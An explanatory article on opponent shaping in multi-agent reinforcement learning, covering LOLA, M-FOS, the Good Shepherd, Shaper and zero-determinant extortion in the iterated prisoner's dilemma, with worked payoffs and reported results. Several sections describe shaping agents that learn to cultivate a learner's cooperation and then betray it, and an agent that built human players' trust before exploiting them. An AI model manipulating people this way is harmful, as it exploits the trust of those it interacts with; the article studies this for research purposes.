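# Agents that learn to shape other learning agents, and the risk of exploitation and deception

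## What does it mean for one agent to shape another's learning?

Opponent shaping is a branch of machine learning that studies agents which influence how other agents learn. It belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and it takes most of its test cases from game theory. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, presented what they believed to be the first such method. Since 2022 researchers have also trained agents that learn by trial and error how to steer another learner over many rounds of its training. The name is a little misleading, because Foerster and colleagues use "opponent" for any other agent in a game, even one that an agent could gain a lot by cooperating with. "Co-player" is more neutral.

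### Policies, rewards and small updates

In this literature, an agent is a program that observes something, acts, and receives a number called the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. In a large system the policy is a neural network with a great many adjustable numbers, but in the simplest repeated games five numbers are enough.

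Reinforcement learning improves the policy in small steps. After the agent has acted for a while, the learning algorithm estimates how much the total reward would change if each adjustable number went up slightly. The list of these estimates is the gradient. The algorithm then moves every number a short way in the direction that raises reward, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times. A factor called the learning rate sets the length of each step.

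The procedure works best when the rest of the world keeps behaving the same way, as a sink does. Another learning agent's behavior changes as it learns. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that an agent's own actions affect how the other one changes, because the other learns from a history that both produced.

### The prisoner's dilemma

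In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. When two drivers merge into one lane, for example, each wants to go first but neither wants a crash. Such games lie between those like chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and those where the players want the same thing, like two people carrying a sofa up a staircase.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and each cell below gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

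| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **First defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, the payoffs represent years in prison, so none is above zero. Defecting always raises a player's own payoff by one, from −1 to 0 against a cooperator and from −3 to −2 against a defector. It also lowers the other player's payoff by two. If both defect, each serves two years instead of the one they would each serve if both cooperated.

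Repeating the game changes the incentives, because each player can now respond to the other's earlier moves. The best-known strategy for doing this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, and it won both. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, while a player who always cooperates gets −1 in every round, so cooperating is better over a long game.

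Mutual defection is still stable, because a player gains nothing by cooperating with one that will always defect. Meulemans and colleagues note that mutual tit-for-tat and unconditional mutual defection are both Nash equilibria of the infinitely repeated game, meaning that neither player can do better by changing its policy alone. Game theory therefore doesn't determine which of the two a pair of learners will reach.

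### Why two naive learners end up defecting

A naive learner improves its own reward and treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. After each episode, one complete play of the game, it makes this update:

new policy = old policy + learning rate × gradient of own reward

The gradient indicates which changes to the learner's behaviour would have led to higher reward against the co-player's most recent policy. It leaves out any effect the learner's behaviour has on what the co-player learns.

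In a simplified case, the learner's policy is a single number *p*, its probability of cooperating, and the co-player's is *q*. With the payoffs above, the learner's expected reward per round is −2 − *p* + 2*q*, which has a slope of −1 with respect to *p* for any *q*. Suppose both players start at one half, where each expects −1.5, and both have a learning rate of 0.1. After one update each has dropped to 0.4, and after five both always defect and get −2. Given the other's policy at the time, each player gained 0.1 from each of its own steps, but it lost 0.2 from each of the other's.

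Memory of past moves could in principle let naive learners learn to cooperate. Suppose the co-player's chance of cooperating is higher by an amount *d* after the learner has cooperated than after it has defected. Over a long game the slope becomes 2*d* − 1, so the naive update moves toward cooperation when *d* is above one half and toward defection when it is below. Tit-for-tat has a *d* of 1, so the learner moves toward cooperation against it, but random starting policies seldom react strongly enough for *d* to reach one half. As both players move toward defection, they reciprocate less, which gives each less reason to learn to cooperate.

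Foerster and colleagues ran the fuller version, in which a policy consists of five probabilities: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners finished with an average reward of −1.98 per round, which means they both defected almost all the time. Naive learners with much larger policies can end up the same way. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small language model against each other as naive learners, and they also settled on mutual defection.

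### What a shaping agent does differently

One agent shapes another's learning when it chooses its behaviour for the effect on how the other learns, accepting a worse result now so that the other will behave differently later. Suppose a toddler in a supermarket queue is screaming for sweets. Handing over the sweets stops the noise at once and is the best response to the immediate situation. A parent who is shaping the child's learning holds out, then produces a biscuit later when the child asks quietly. This parent puts up with more screaming in the queue, but probably has less of it over the next month.

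Shaping in machine learning has the same structure. A shaping agent, or shaper, chooses its behaviour to influence how another agent learns. This behaviour becomes part of the experience that the other agent's algorithm learns from. The shaper doesn't need access to the other agent's code or the power to alter its rewards.

An agent can predict how another agent will learn without shaping that learning. Foerster and colleagues make this distinction precise. Write V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the first player's expected reward when the two policies are θ₁ and θ₂. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to raise this quantity with θ₂ held constant. An agent that anticipates its co-player's next update, Δθ₂, can instead try to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). If it treats Δθ₂ as fixed, it only finds the best reply to the co-player's predicted next policy, as an earlier method by Zhang and Lesser did. The method of Foerster and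 colleagues uses the fact that Δθ₂ itself depends on θ₁, so its gradient contains an extra term for how a change in the first player's behaviour would change the second player's update. In the prisoner's dilemma, a predictor that sees its co-player is about to defect more often defects too, whereas a shaper can take into account that answering cooperation with cooperation would lead the co-player to learn to cooperate more.

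Shaping also differs from attacking a fixed policy. Someone who discovers that a chess program always mishandles one endgame can exploit that existing weakness indefinitely, because the program doesn't change. A shaper can create a weakness that its co-player did not have at the start, and may have to keep working to maintain it because the co-player is still learning.

A co-player with frozen weights can still learn by adapting within an episode to what it has observed, which is known as in-context learning. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained an agent to recognise an unfamiliar opponent's strategy during play and settle on the best reply. They then froze its weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to draw the first into cooperating on unequal terms by steering its adaptation within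 each episode. For shaping, then, a learner is anything whose behaviour changes systematically with its experience, wherever that change is stored.

### When shaping becomes exploitation

Shaping another agent's learning does not necessarily harm that agent. When Foerster and colleagues paired their shaping method with a naive learner, the shaper averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. The shaper did better than the naive learner, but both did much better than the −1.99 that two naive learners got in the same comparison.

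Exploitation here means that the shaper gets more than it would from mutual cooperation and the co-player gets less. An uneven split alone is not enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper must average above −1 and the co-player below −1, so the pairing just described does not qualify. The players' payoffs in a round of this game never total more than −2, so if the shaper averages above −1, the co-player must fall below −1 by at least as much. In other games, both players may be able to do better than under mutual cooperation, or the shaper may gain without leaving the co-player worse off, so both conditions need checking.

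A co-player that averages between −2 and −1 does worse than under mutual cooperation but better than under mutual defection. Extortion, a fixed strategy that makes cooperation the co-player's best reply while the extortioner takes the larger share, works in this range. An average below −2 is a stronger result, because a player who always defects gets 0 or −2 in every round and so can secure at least −2 without knowing anything about its partner. A learner that ends up with less would have done better to always defect instead of learning.

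That has happened in experiments. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports a naive learner that averaged −2.14 against a shaper that averaged −0.51. A player who has found the best reply to a fixed strategy scores at least −2, because it can always defect throughout, so the learner's further loss must come from the learning itself. The Cooperative AI Foundation explains that the learner's updates are too slow to reach the best reply in one step, and the shaper can take advantage of the delay.

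The one-number learner from before illustrates the size of that delay. Suppose a shaper has played tit-for-tat long enough to bring the learner to full cooperation, and then switches to defecting every time. In the next episode the shaper gets 0 per round and the learner gets −3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the learner's probability of cooperating falls by only 0.1 per episode. Over the first five episodes after the switch, the shaper averages −0.4 per round and the learner −2.8. By the sixth, the shaper is back to −1, no better than continued cooperation would have given it, and it must teach the learner to cooperate again before it can repeat the exploitation. At a learning rate of 0.01, the profitable stretch would last fifty episodes. Real learners have more complicated policies, but the same reasoning applies. Updating slowly usually makes training more stable, but here it also gives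 a partner more time to profit from a habit that no longer benefits the learner.

In this example, the shaper taught the learner to cooperate in the same way whether it meant to keep cooperating or to switch and exploit the learner, so its play before the switch would not distinguish the two. The central question about shaping agents is therefore when a shaper keeps cooperating with a partner it has taught to cooperate, and when it exploits that partner. Whether the switch amounts to deception is a separate question, which depends on how one defines deception.

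The research supports both expectations. Meulemans and colleagues observe that in earlier experiments, adding a single agent that took learning into account to a group of naive learners often left everyone better off and avoided mutual defection. Weis and colleagues hold that the best strategy against a naive learner is to make it more cooperative and then exploit it, but that two agents trying this on each other push each other toward cooperation. The shaper's objective also matters, even when the learner is human. A LessWrong essay, *opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation*, describes an experiment by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), who trained agents on a simulation of how people learn and then let them play against real people. An agent rewarded for its own profit built up the players' trust and then betrayed it, while one rewarded for fairness led them to equitable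 outcomes.

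## How does an agent learn to shape others by trial and error?

LOLA, the shaping method of Foerster and colleagues, calculates how the shaper's behaviour will affect its co-player's next update. Two methods from 2022 don't use this calculation. Their shapers play against one learner after another, each time from the start of the learner's training, and keep whatever behaviour earns the most reward over that whole training period.

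### The LOLA update

As before, V₁ is the shaper's expected reward, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the two policies. V₂ is the co-player's expected reward. Foerster and colleagues treat the co-player's next step as a naive update, η∇₂V₂, where η is its learning rate. They assume that this step is small, approximate its effect on V₁ with a straight line, and differentiate the result. This gives the rule

change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

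where δ is the shaper's own step length, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The part before the plus sign is the ordinary naive update. In the part after it, ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in the shaper's policy would redirect the co-player's learning, and ∇₂V₁ measures how much the shaper would gain from that.

A simple case of the prisoner's dilemma shows how the added term affects the update. Let *d* again be the amount by which one player's cooperation raises the other's chance of cooperating in return. Here, the shaper is the one responding, and the learner cooperates with probability *q* regardless of earlier moves. Raising *d* lowers the shaper's reward at a rate of *q*, because the shaper cooperates more often and each extra cooperation lowers its payoff by one. But the learner's slope is 2*d* − 1, so raising *d* also makes the learner's next step more cooperative,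 at a rate of 2η. Extra cooperation from the learner raises the shaper's payoff at a rate of 2 − *d*. The LOLA update therefore raises *d* when 2η(2 − *d*) is greater than *q*.

With *q* at one half and *d* at zero, the cost is 0.5 and the benefit is 4η, where η is the learner's learning rate. If η is 0.2, the benefit is 0.8, so the shaper starts to reciprocate. If η is 0.05, the benefit is only 0.2, so it doesn't. Three updates at the slower rate would have made reciprocity worthwhile, but the LOLA rule includes the effect of only one.

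This short horizon is LOLA's first limit. A shaper could in principle differentiate through many of the co-player's updates instead of one, but the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. Lu and colleagues note that Meta-MAPG, a related method with a longer horizon, reached only seven updates in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Estimates of second derivatives from sampled play are also noisy, which makes learning unstable.

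To compute LOLA's added term, the shaper also needs the co-player's policy parameters, rewards and learning rule, which one agent seldom knows about another. Foerster and colleagues tried to remove the need for the parameters by estimating the co-player's policy from its observed moves. They tested this in the Coin Game, where two players on a small grid gain a point for any coin they pick up, but the other player loses two points if the coin was the other's colour. When pairs of LOLA agents had access to each other's true parameters, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour. With the estimate, the figure fell to about 60%, not far above the half expected from players who ignore colour. One difficulty is that many different settings of a neural network's weights produce the same behaviour, so moves alone can't reveal which setting the co-player has.

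Finally, the rule treats the co-player as a naive learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, neither allows for the other's steering. *COLA* (2022), which proposes a more consistent version of the rule, calls this behaviour "arrogant". A designer can build a second-order agent that expects a LOLA opponent, which requires third derivatives, but someone else can then build a third-order agent, and so on indefinitely. The rule can go wrong even against a naive learner, because the shaper has to assume a learning rate η that may differ from the real one.

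### The meta-game

Lu and colleagues address these problems with Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS). They treat the co-player's whole course of learning as a second game, the meta-game, in which each step is a full episode of the original game. For the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the meta-game has the following parts.

- The meta-state is the pair of policies that the players used in the last episode. Each policy consists of five probabilities, so the meta-state is ten numbers.
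- The meta-action is the shaper's choice of policy for the next episode, which is five numbers.
- The meta-reward is the shaper's total reward in that episode.

The co-player's learning algorithm determines how one meta-state leads to the next, so for the shaper it is part of the environment. A robot can learn how far a mug slides across a table by pushing it many times, without an equation for friction. Similarly, the shaper can learn how a co-player's policy responds to a given kind of treatment without differentiating through the co-player's learning algorithm.

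A second policy, the meta-policy, chooses the meta-actions. For matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where a small table gives all the payoffs, Lu and colleagues used a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. Training goes through this loop:

1. Both players start with random policies.
2. They play an episode.
3. The co-player updates its policy with its own learning algorithm.
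4. The meta-policy reads the meta-state and produces the shaper's next policy.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the trial ends, after 100 episodes in the matrix games.
6. The training algorithm adjusts the meta-policy to raise the shaper's total over the trial, discards the co-player and returns to step 1.

The two agents therefore learn on different timescales. The co-player learns after every episode, while the meta-policy's weights stay the same until the trial is over. The shaper can still behave differently from one episode to the next, because the same meta-policy produces different outputs for different meta-states. For example, the shaper might play tit-for-tat against a learner that still defects, and defect against one that reliably cooperates.

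"Model-free" means that the shaper has no model of how its co-player learns, but it can still have a great deal of information. In the matrix games, M-FOS receives the co-player's exact policy after every episode, which a real partner would rarely disclose. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason to look for a method that needs less information.

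Reading and writing whole policies also becomes impractical once the policies are neural networks with thousands of weights. For the Coin Game, Lu and colleagues therefore split the shaper into two recurrent networks, each of which keeps a running summary of what it has processed, called its hidden state. One network processes a record of the last episode and condenses it into a short list of numbers. The other takes that list as an extra input and plays the next episode. This version has no access to the co-player's parameters and observes only the effects of its actions.

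### Two ways to search for a meta-policy

The meta-game is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so standard methods apply to it. Lu and colleagues used two, one of which is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used gradient method. PPO raises the probability of choices that led to better-than-expected results and limits how far a single update can change the policy. It computes gradients only through the shaper's own network, so the co-player can remain a black box.

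A genetic algorithm is a cruder method that makes many randomly altered copies of the network (2,048 in this case), runs trials with each, and builds the next generation from the best. Lu and colleagues ran both methods in the matrix games and reported whichever did better against each co-player. Their headline scores in those games therefore indicate how well a shaper can do with a suitable choice of optimiser, but not whether either optimiser would find such a strategy every time.

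### The Good Shepherd and Shaper

At about the same time, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) proposed a simpler design in *The Good Shepherd*, with institutions in mind, such as a tax authority that sets its rules and then watches citizens adapt to them. Their shaper, which they call a mechanism, keeps one policy for the whole trial while a co-player with a random starting policy makes 50 gradient updates against it. The training algorithm adds up the mechanism's rewards during the trial, adjusts the mechanism's policy slightly, and repeats with a new co-player, 10,000 times in the matrix games.

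Balaguer and colleagues built two versions. One differentiates through all 50 of the co-player's updates, which requires full access to the co-player's workings. It extends LOLA's idea to a longer horizon but keeps the mechanism fixed while the co-player learns. The other uses evolution strategies, which don't need that access. It adds random noise ε, with standard deviation σ, to the mechanism's policy parameters, runs a trial with each of 256 noisy copies, and averages ε × (total reward) / σ over them. The average points towards the parameter changes that tended to come with high total reward. Across twelve two-player games, mechanisms from both versions did as well as the best of the familiar fixed strategies they were compared with, and in the prisoner's dilemma they did considerably better.

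M-FOS needs two networks to avoid being a fixed mechanism. Fixed rules can be a strength in an institution such as a tax system, because people need to know them, but they are a handicap in other settings. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) argued that one network is enough. Their method, Shaper, is a single recurrent network that plays the game directly. Its hidden state carries over between episodes and resets only when a new trial begins, so the network that chooses moves also accumulates evidence about how the co-player is changing. In the matrix games, Shaper had 1,104 adjustable parameters, against 5,360 for their version of M-FOS. Garcia Segura and colleagues, who later applied shaping to language models, also regard M-FOS's use of two agents as an obstacle to scaling.

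Khan and colleagues also found that only evolutionary training worked in their longest games. A likely reason is that a gradient method has to estimate which moves led to a gain much later, and a trial of 100 episodes with 100 rounds each contains 10,000 moves. Evolution strategies need only the total reward for the trial.

Learning algorithms commonly play a batch of games in parallel and make one update from all of them. When a co-player learns this way, a shaper that follows only one of the games sees a small part of the experience behind the update. Khan and colleagues address this by averaging the shaper's hidden states across the batch, while letting each copy keep some information about its own game. They point out that M-FOS already did something similar without discussing it. When they tested the averaging separately, it made M-FOS learn faster in the prisoner's dilemma but made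 no significant difference in the other tests, including those of Shaper itself.

### History and context

Khan and colleagues compare these designs in terms of two kinds of memory, history and context. History is what the shaper remembers from the current episode. Tit-for-tat needs a little history, because a player must know the other's last move to copy it. Context is what the shaper remembers from the whole trial, including earlier episodes. It contains evidence about how the co-player learns, such as how quickly it abandons a habit that no longer earns reward.

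Shaper has both history and context. M-FOS has history in the network that plays the game, and some context in the network that takes the last episode as input. The Good Shepherd has no context and, in the matrix games, only one round of history, because its policy depends on what both players did in the previous round.

A shaper that cannot adapt during a trial is a fixed target for the learner it plays against. Khan and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. If a fixed policy plays rock slightly too often, the learner gradually shifts to paper and keeps winning for the rest of the trial. The only fixed policy the learner cannot exploit plays each move a third of the time, which earns zero on average. A shaper with memory can let the learner drift towards paper, switch to scissors, and switch again once the learner begins to counter scissors.

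In game theory, the Stackelberg value is the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy first, when the other player then plays its best reply. A fixed policy can't earn more than this once a learner has found its best reply. The value is zero in rock-paper-scissors, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma a fixed policy can do much better, for example through extortion. The Good Shepherd can therefore succeed in the prisoner's dilemma and still have nothing to gain in games of pure conflict.

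Experiments that remove parts of the memory support this account. Khan and colleagues used matching pennies, in which one player wins when two coins match and the other when they differ. They wiped Shaper's hidden state after every episode, leaving it with history but no context. With episodes of only two rounds, its average reward fell from 0.5 to zero. With episodes of 100 rounds, it stayed at 0.5, because the shaper had enough time to work out the co-player's current policy from that episode alone.

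In another test, the co-player stopped learning after two episodes of the prisoner's dilemma, which had not happened during the shaper's training. Shaper adjusted by defecting, whether the co-player had stopped while cooperating or while defecting, which is the best reply in both cases. The Good Shepherd kept using a strategy suited to a co-player that was still learning. Context therefore gave Shaper some ability to cope with an unfamiliar change in its partner, although the change was simple and the game was otherwise familiar.

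### A trial of ten episodes

As a simplified example of what the training objective rewards, suppose a trial lasts ten episodes and each episode gives each agent one payoff from the prisoner's dilemma table. In a cooperative episode, the shaper plays something like tit-for-tat, so that the learner gets a higher payoff by cooperating than by defecting.

The learner starts out willing to cooperate. If the shaper defects from the beginning, the learner has no established habit and switches to defection after one episode. If the shaper first rewards cooperation for at least four episodes, the habit is stronger, and the learner keeps cooperating for four episodes after the shaper begins to defect. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the delay that comes from learning in small steps.

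| Shaper's behaviour | Shaper's total | Learner's total | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates throughout | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| Defects throughout | −18 | −21 | −39 |
| Cooperates for four episodes, then defects for six | −8 | −20 | −28 |
| Cooperates for six episodes, then defects for four | −6 | −18 | −24 |

If the shaper always defects, it scores 0 in the first episode and −2 in each of the other nine, for a total of −18. This maximizes its score in the first episode but gives the lowest total of the four strategies. If it cooperates for four episodes and then defects, it scores a total of −4 over the first four, 0 in each of the next four before the learner starts defecting too, and −2 in each of the last two. Its total of −8 is better than the −10 from steady cooperation, while the learner ends up with −20.

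The training algorithm raises the shaper's total, and in this example cooperating for a while and then betraying gives a higher total than cooperating honestly. An algorithm that tries enough variations will tend to find this strategy, even though exploitation isn't mentioned in the objective. It may also find the better timing in the last row, where the shaper waits until just before the end to defect and avoids the two episodes of mutual defection.

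The last row shows an effect of giving the trial a fixed end. The shaper loses nothing by teaching the learner to distrust it just before the trial ends, so a final defection would raise its score even if the learner took only one episode to respond. If the trial went on indefinitely, the shaper would have to restore the learner's cooperation before exploiting it again. Compared with steady cooperation, the shaper gains four points from four episodes of exploitation and loses one point in each episode of mutual defection. Repeating the cycle would then raise its score only if restoring cooperation took fewer than four episodes of mutual defection. Slow learning can therefore both help and hurt the shaper, since a learner that is slow to stop cooperating may also be slow to start again.

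Which behaviour scores best depends on the shaper's objective. The combined total in the table is highest when both players cooperate throughout, so a shaper that maximised it would have no reason to defect. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that when M-FOS, Lu and colleagues' method, maximised the average reward of all players instead of its own, it steered every co-player tested into full cooperation and cooperated in return.

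Balaguer and colleagues applied the same principle to people. In their game, four participants each decide how much of their money to put into a common pool, which grows by 60%, and a mechanism then divides the pool. The researchers used simulated learners to train the mechanism to maximise the participants' average welfare, then had 236 groups of four people play ten rounds each under different mechanisms. The trained mechanism produced higher welfare than the redistribution rules they compared it with. One weakness of the result is that random moves replaced those of people who dropped out, so the researchers had to remove 39% of the responses from the analysis.

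### What the training requires

A shaper of this kind needs to practise on a large number of learners. In the prisoner's dilemma, Khan and colleagues trained Shaper for 5,000 generations with 1,000 variants in each. If every variant played at least one trial of 100 episodes per generation, training involved at least 500 million co-player updates. The Good Shepherd used fewer, with 500,000 for the version that uses gradients and 128 million for the version that uses evolution strategies. For a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, Khan and colleagues report that training any one of the three designs took about five days on eight graphics processors.

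Each trial has to begin with a fresh learner. A cycle of cooperation and betrayal changes the learner's policy, so the shaper can't use the same learner to find out whether a different opening would have worked better. Resetting the learner is easy in a simulation but usually impossible with a real trading partner or a human user, so the shaper would have to practise beforehand on copies or reasonable imitations of them. The Cooperative AI Foundation raises the related problem that training self-driving cars requires many episodes, some of which could be fatal.

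The amount of experience needed also rises steeply with the size of the game. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (Fung, Wan and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified M-FOS that divides the possible policies into a finite grid. Fung and colleagues proved an upper bound on the experience it needs to come close to the best meta-policy it could learn, and the bound grows exponentially with the number of states and actions in the underlying game and with the number of agents. The grid is large even in the prisoner's dilemma, where the meta-state consists of ten probabilities. If each can take ten values, there are ten billion meta-states. In matching pennies, they found that the experience their method needed in practice also grew exponentially. These results don't rule out methods that need less experience, since neural networks can generalise between similar policies without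 visiting every cell of a grid. But they do suggest that success in a game with five-number policies is weak evidence that the same approach will be practical in a much larger one.

The learners that an agent practices with must also resemble its eventual partner. Khan and colleagues tested their shapers on co-players that had not appeared in training, but these were new random starts of the same kind of naive learner in the same game. M-FOS and Shaper are also limited to the game they trained on, because everything they have learned about steering a co-player is stored in a network built for that game.

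Lee and colleagues try to reduce this dependence by training a network to serve as an update rule. The network replaces the naive gradient step and adjusts a separate policy after each match. It is trained with a mixture of naive learners, copies of itself, and players that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. Once trained, it uses only the agent's own payoffs and what happened in its matches, without access to the co-player's policy, parameters or rewards. Because the rule is separate from the policy it adjusts, it can be used in another game without retraining. Lee and colleagues test this by applying a rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma to two other matrix games. In their own tournament, their method had the highest average normalised score, ahead of methods that do observe the co-player's policy or parameters. The work is still a preprint, but the ranking suggests that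 a trained shaper can do without most of this privileged information if it has practised with enough learners beforehand.

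## How far can a shaping agent exploit a learner in the prisoner's dilemma?

A player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can use a single fixed strategy to take most of the gains from cooperation, while ignoring how its partner learns. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved this when game theorists generally assumed that no simple strategy could enforce an unfair split. Their result also shows roughly how much a player can earn from a partner that always finds its best reply. A shaping agent that earns more must be profiting from something else, such as the partner's delay in learning.

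### Extortion with a fixed strategy

Either player can secure −2 per round by always defecting, so it makes sense to measure gains from there. An extortionate strategy forces the long-run average scores to satisfy

own score + 2 = *k* × (other's score + 2)

whatever the other player does. Press and Dyson call *k* the extortion factor. If *k* is 3, the extortioner gains three points over mutual defection for every point the co-player gains.

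One strategy with a factor of 3 is a variant of tit-for-tat. The player always defects after the co-player defects, but after the co-player cooperates, it cooperates with probability 5/7 instead of always.

With these payoffs, a player who cooperates loses one point and gives the other player two. Suppose the co-player cooperates in a fraction *y* of rounds, so the extortioner cooperates in (5/7)*y* of them. Relative to the mutual-defection payoff of −2, the extortioner gains 2*y* − (5/7)*y* = (9/7)*y*, and the co-player gains (10/7)*y* − *y* = (3/7)*y*. The extortioner's gain is three times the co-player's for any *y*, so the co-player can't change the ratio by changing when or why it cooperates.

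The co-player's gain still rises with *y*, so its best reply is to cooperate in every round. The extortioner then averages −0.71 and the co-player −1.57. This counts as exploitation, but the co-player would only do worse by resisting. Press and Dyson also prove that neither a longer memory nor quick changes of strategy would help it.

They found these strategies through an argument that covers every repeated game with two players and two moves. When both players respond only to the previous round, the long-run average of any combination of their scores is proportional to a determinant, a number calculated from a square grid of entries. One column of the grid depends only on the first player's strategy, and another contains the chosen combination of payoffs. If the first player picks a strategy that makes these two columns identical, the determinant is zero, so the average of that combination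 is zero too. Such strategies are therefore called zero-determinant strategies.

A player can use this method to fix the co-player's score as well as to extort. If a player cooperates with probability 3/4 after the co-player cooperates and 1/4 after it defects, the co-player will score −1.5 whatever it does. Other probabilities can set the co-player's score anywhere between −2 and −1, although no player can fix its own score this way. Press and Dyson point out that a player could slowly vary this score to reward any behaviour it liked, and so guide how the co-player evolves. In effect, they described a form of shaping a decade before M-FOS.

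The table shows how the scores change as the extortion factor *k* rises, assuming that the co-player always cooperates. The extortioner returns cooperation with probability (*k* + 2)/(2*k* + 1).

| Extortion factor | Chance of returning cooperation | Extortioner's score | Co-player's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 4/5 | −0.80 | −1.40 |
| 3 | 5/7 | −0.71 | −1.57 |
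| 10 | 4/7 | −0.57 | −1.86 |
| Limit | 1/2 | −0.50 | −2.00 |

At the limit, the co-player gets −2 however often it cooperates, so it no longer has a reason to cooperate. No fixed strategy can beat −0.5 against a best reply. A co-player that replies well never gets less than −2, so the player using the fixed strategy must cooperate at least half as often as the co-player does. Even if the co-player cooperates in every round, the player using the fixed strategy must cooperate in at least half of them, and so averages at most −0.5. The Stackelberg value of this game is therefore −0.5, and extortion can get arbitrarily close to it.

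### Why greedier extortion can earn less

A learner has to discover that cooperating increases its reward, but the increase is smaller against a greedier extortioner. For the one-number learner from earlier, which cooperates with probability *p*, the slope of its reward was 2*d* − 1, where *d* was how much its cooperation raised the other player's chance of cooperating. Against an extortioner with factor *k*, this slope is 3/(2*k* + 1), which is 1 for tit-for-tat (*k* = 1), 0.43 for a factor of 3, and 0.015 for a factor of 100.

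Suppose the learner starts at one half, has a learning rate of 0.1, and plays a trial of 100 episodes. Tit-for-tat brings it to full cooperation in 5 episodes, while an extortion factor of 3 takes 12 and a factor of 20 takes 69. With a factor of 100, the learner doesn't reach full cooperation before the trial ends. The extortioner's average payoff over the whole trial is −0.76 with a factor of 3, −0.69 with a factor of 7, −0.79 with a factor of 20 and −1.14 with a factor of 100. The best factor in this example is about 7, so even a purely selfish extortioner has to leave the learner a reasonable share.

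Press and Dyson tested whether a learner that follows the gradient of its own payoff would give in to extortion. They used the more common payoffs, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and an extortion factor of 5. The learner ended up cooperating fully under all ten ways they tried of weighting its steps, scoring 1.59 while the extortioner scored 3.94. They saw the same result in many more runs but did not prove that it always happens.

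This exploitation depends on the learner treating the extortioner's strategy as fixed. A player who believes that the extortioner might change can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope of better terms. But people don't always keep refusing. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which more than half of the extortionate computer players finished above the mutual-cooperation score against human partners.

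### What M-FOS earned from other learners

Lu and colleagues held a round-robin tournament between M-FOS, a naive learner, LOLA and M-MAML, a method that learns a good starting policy and then updates it as a naive learner would. They calculated the expected scores exactly instead of sampling moves. Only M-FOS averaged above −1 against any opponent, and it did so against all three other methods. It cooperated when paired with itself.

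Listing the results of the two optimisers separately gives a less uniform picture than the published table, which shows only the better one.

| Co-player | Optimiser for M-FOS | M-FOS's score | Co-player's score | M-FOS cooperates | Co-player cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | PPO | −0.51 | −2.14 | 40% | 95% |
| Naive learner | Genetic algorithm | −0.75 | −1.69 | 63% | 94% |
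| LOLA | PPO | −1.03 | −1.02 | 98% | 97% |
| LOLA | Genetic algorithm | −0.73 | −2.09 | 36% | 82% |
| M-MAML | PPO | −0.84 | −1.52 | 71% | 93% |
| M-MAML | Genetic algorithm | −0.67 | −1.86 | 54% | 93% |

In its best match against the naive learner, M-FOS cooperated in about 40% of rounds, while the learner cooperated in about 95%. These rates are calculated from the average scores, because with these payoffs each pair of average scores fits only one pair of cooperation rates.

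Neither optimiser produced all of the headline results. PPO pushed the naive learner below −2 but did not exploit LOLA; it and LOLA settled into almost complete cooperation. The genetic algorithm exploited LOLA heavily but left the naive learner at −1.69. Against LOLA, the genetic algorithm's policy earned 0.3 more per round than PPO's, so cooperating was not the best option, and PPO probably just failed to find the better policy. Whether a selfish shaper exploits a given partner can therefore depend on how its designers search for a policy as well as on what they reward.

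The result against LOLA was unexpected because Foerster and colleagues had found that a second-order agent gained nothing extra from playing LOLA, which suggested that LOLA was hard to exploit. A likely weakness is that LOLA models its opponent as taking a naive gradient step, while M-FOS can switch to any policy between episodes. M-MAML had learned to start close to tit-for-tat, which kept its score at −1.25 or better against the naive learner and LOLA, but M-FOS still brought it down to −1.86.

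A co-player's score between −2 and −1 doesn't show whether the shaper gained from the co-player's best reply or from its delay in finding one. To separate the two, Lu and colleagues built a co-player with almost no delay. It sees M-FOS's next policy in advance and takes a thousand steps of gradient ascent before replying, which should bring it very close to the best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71 against this co-player.

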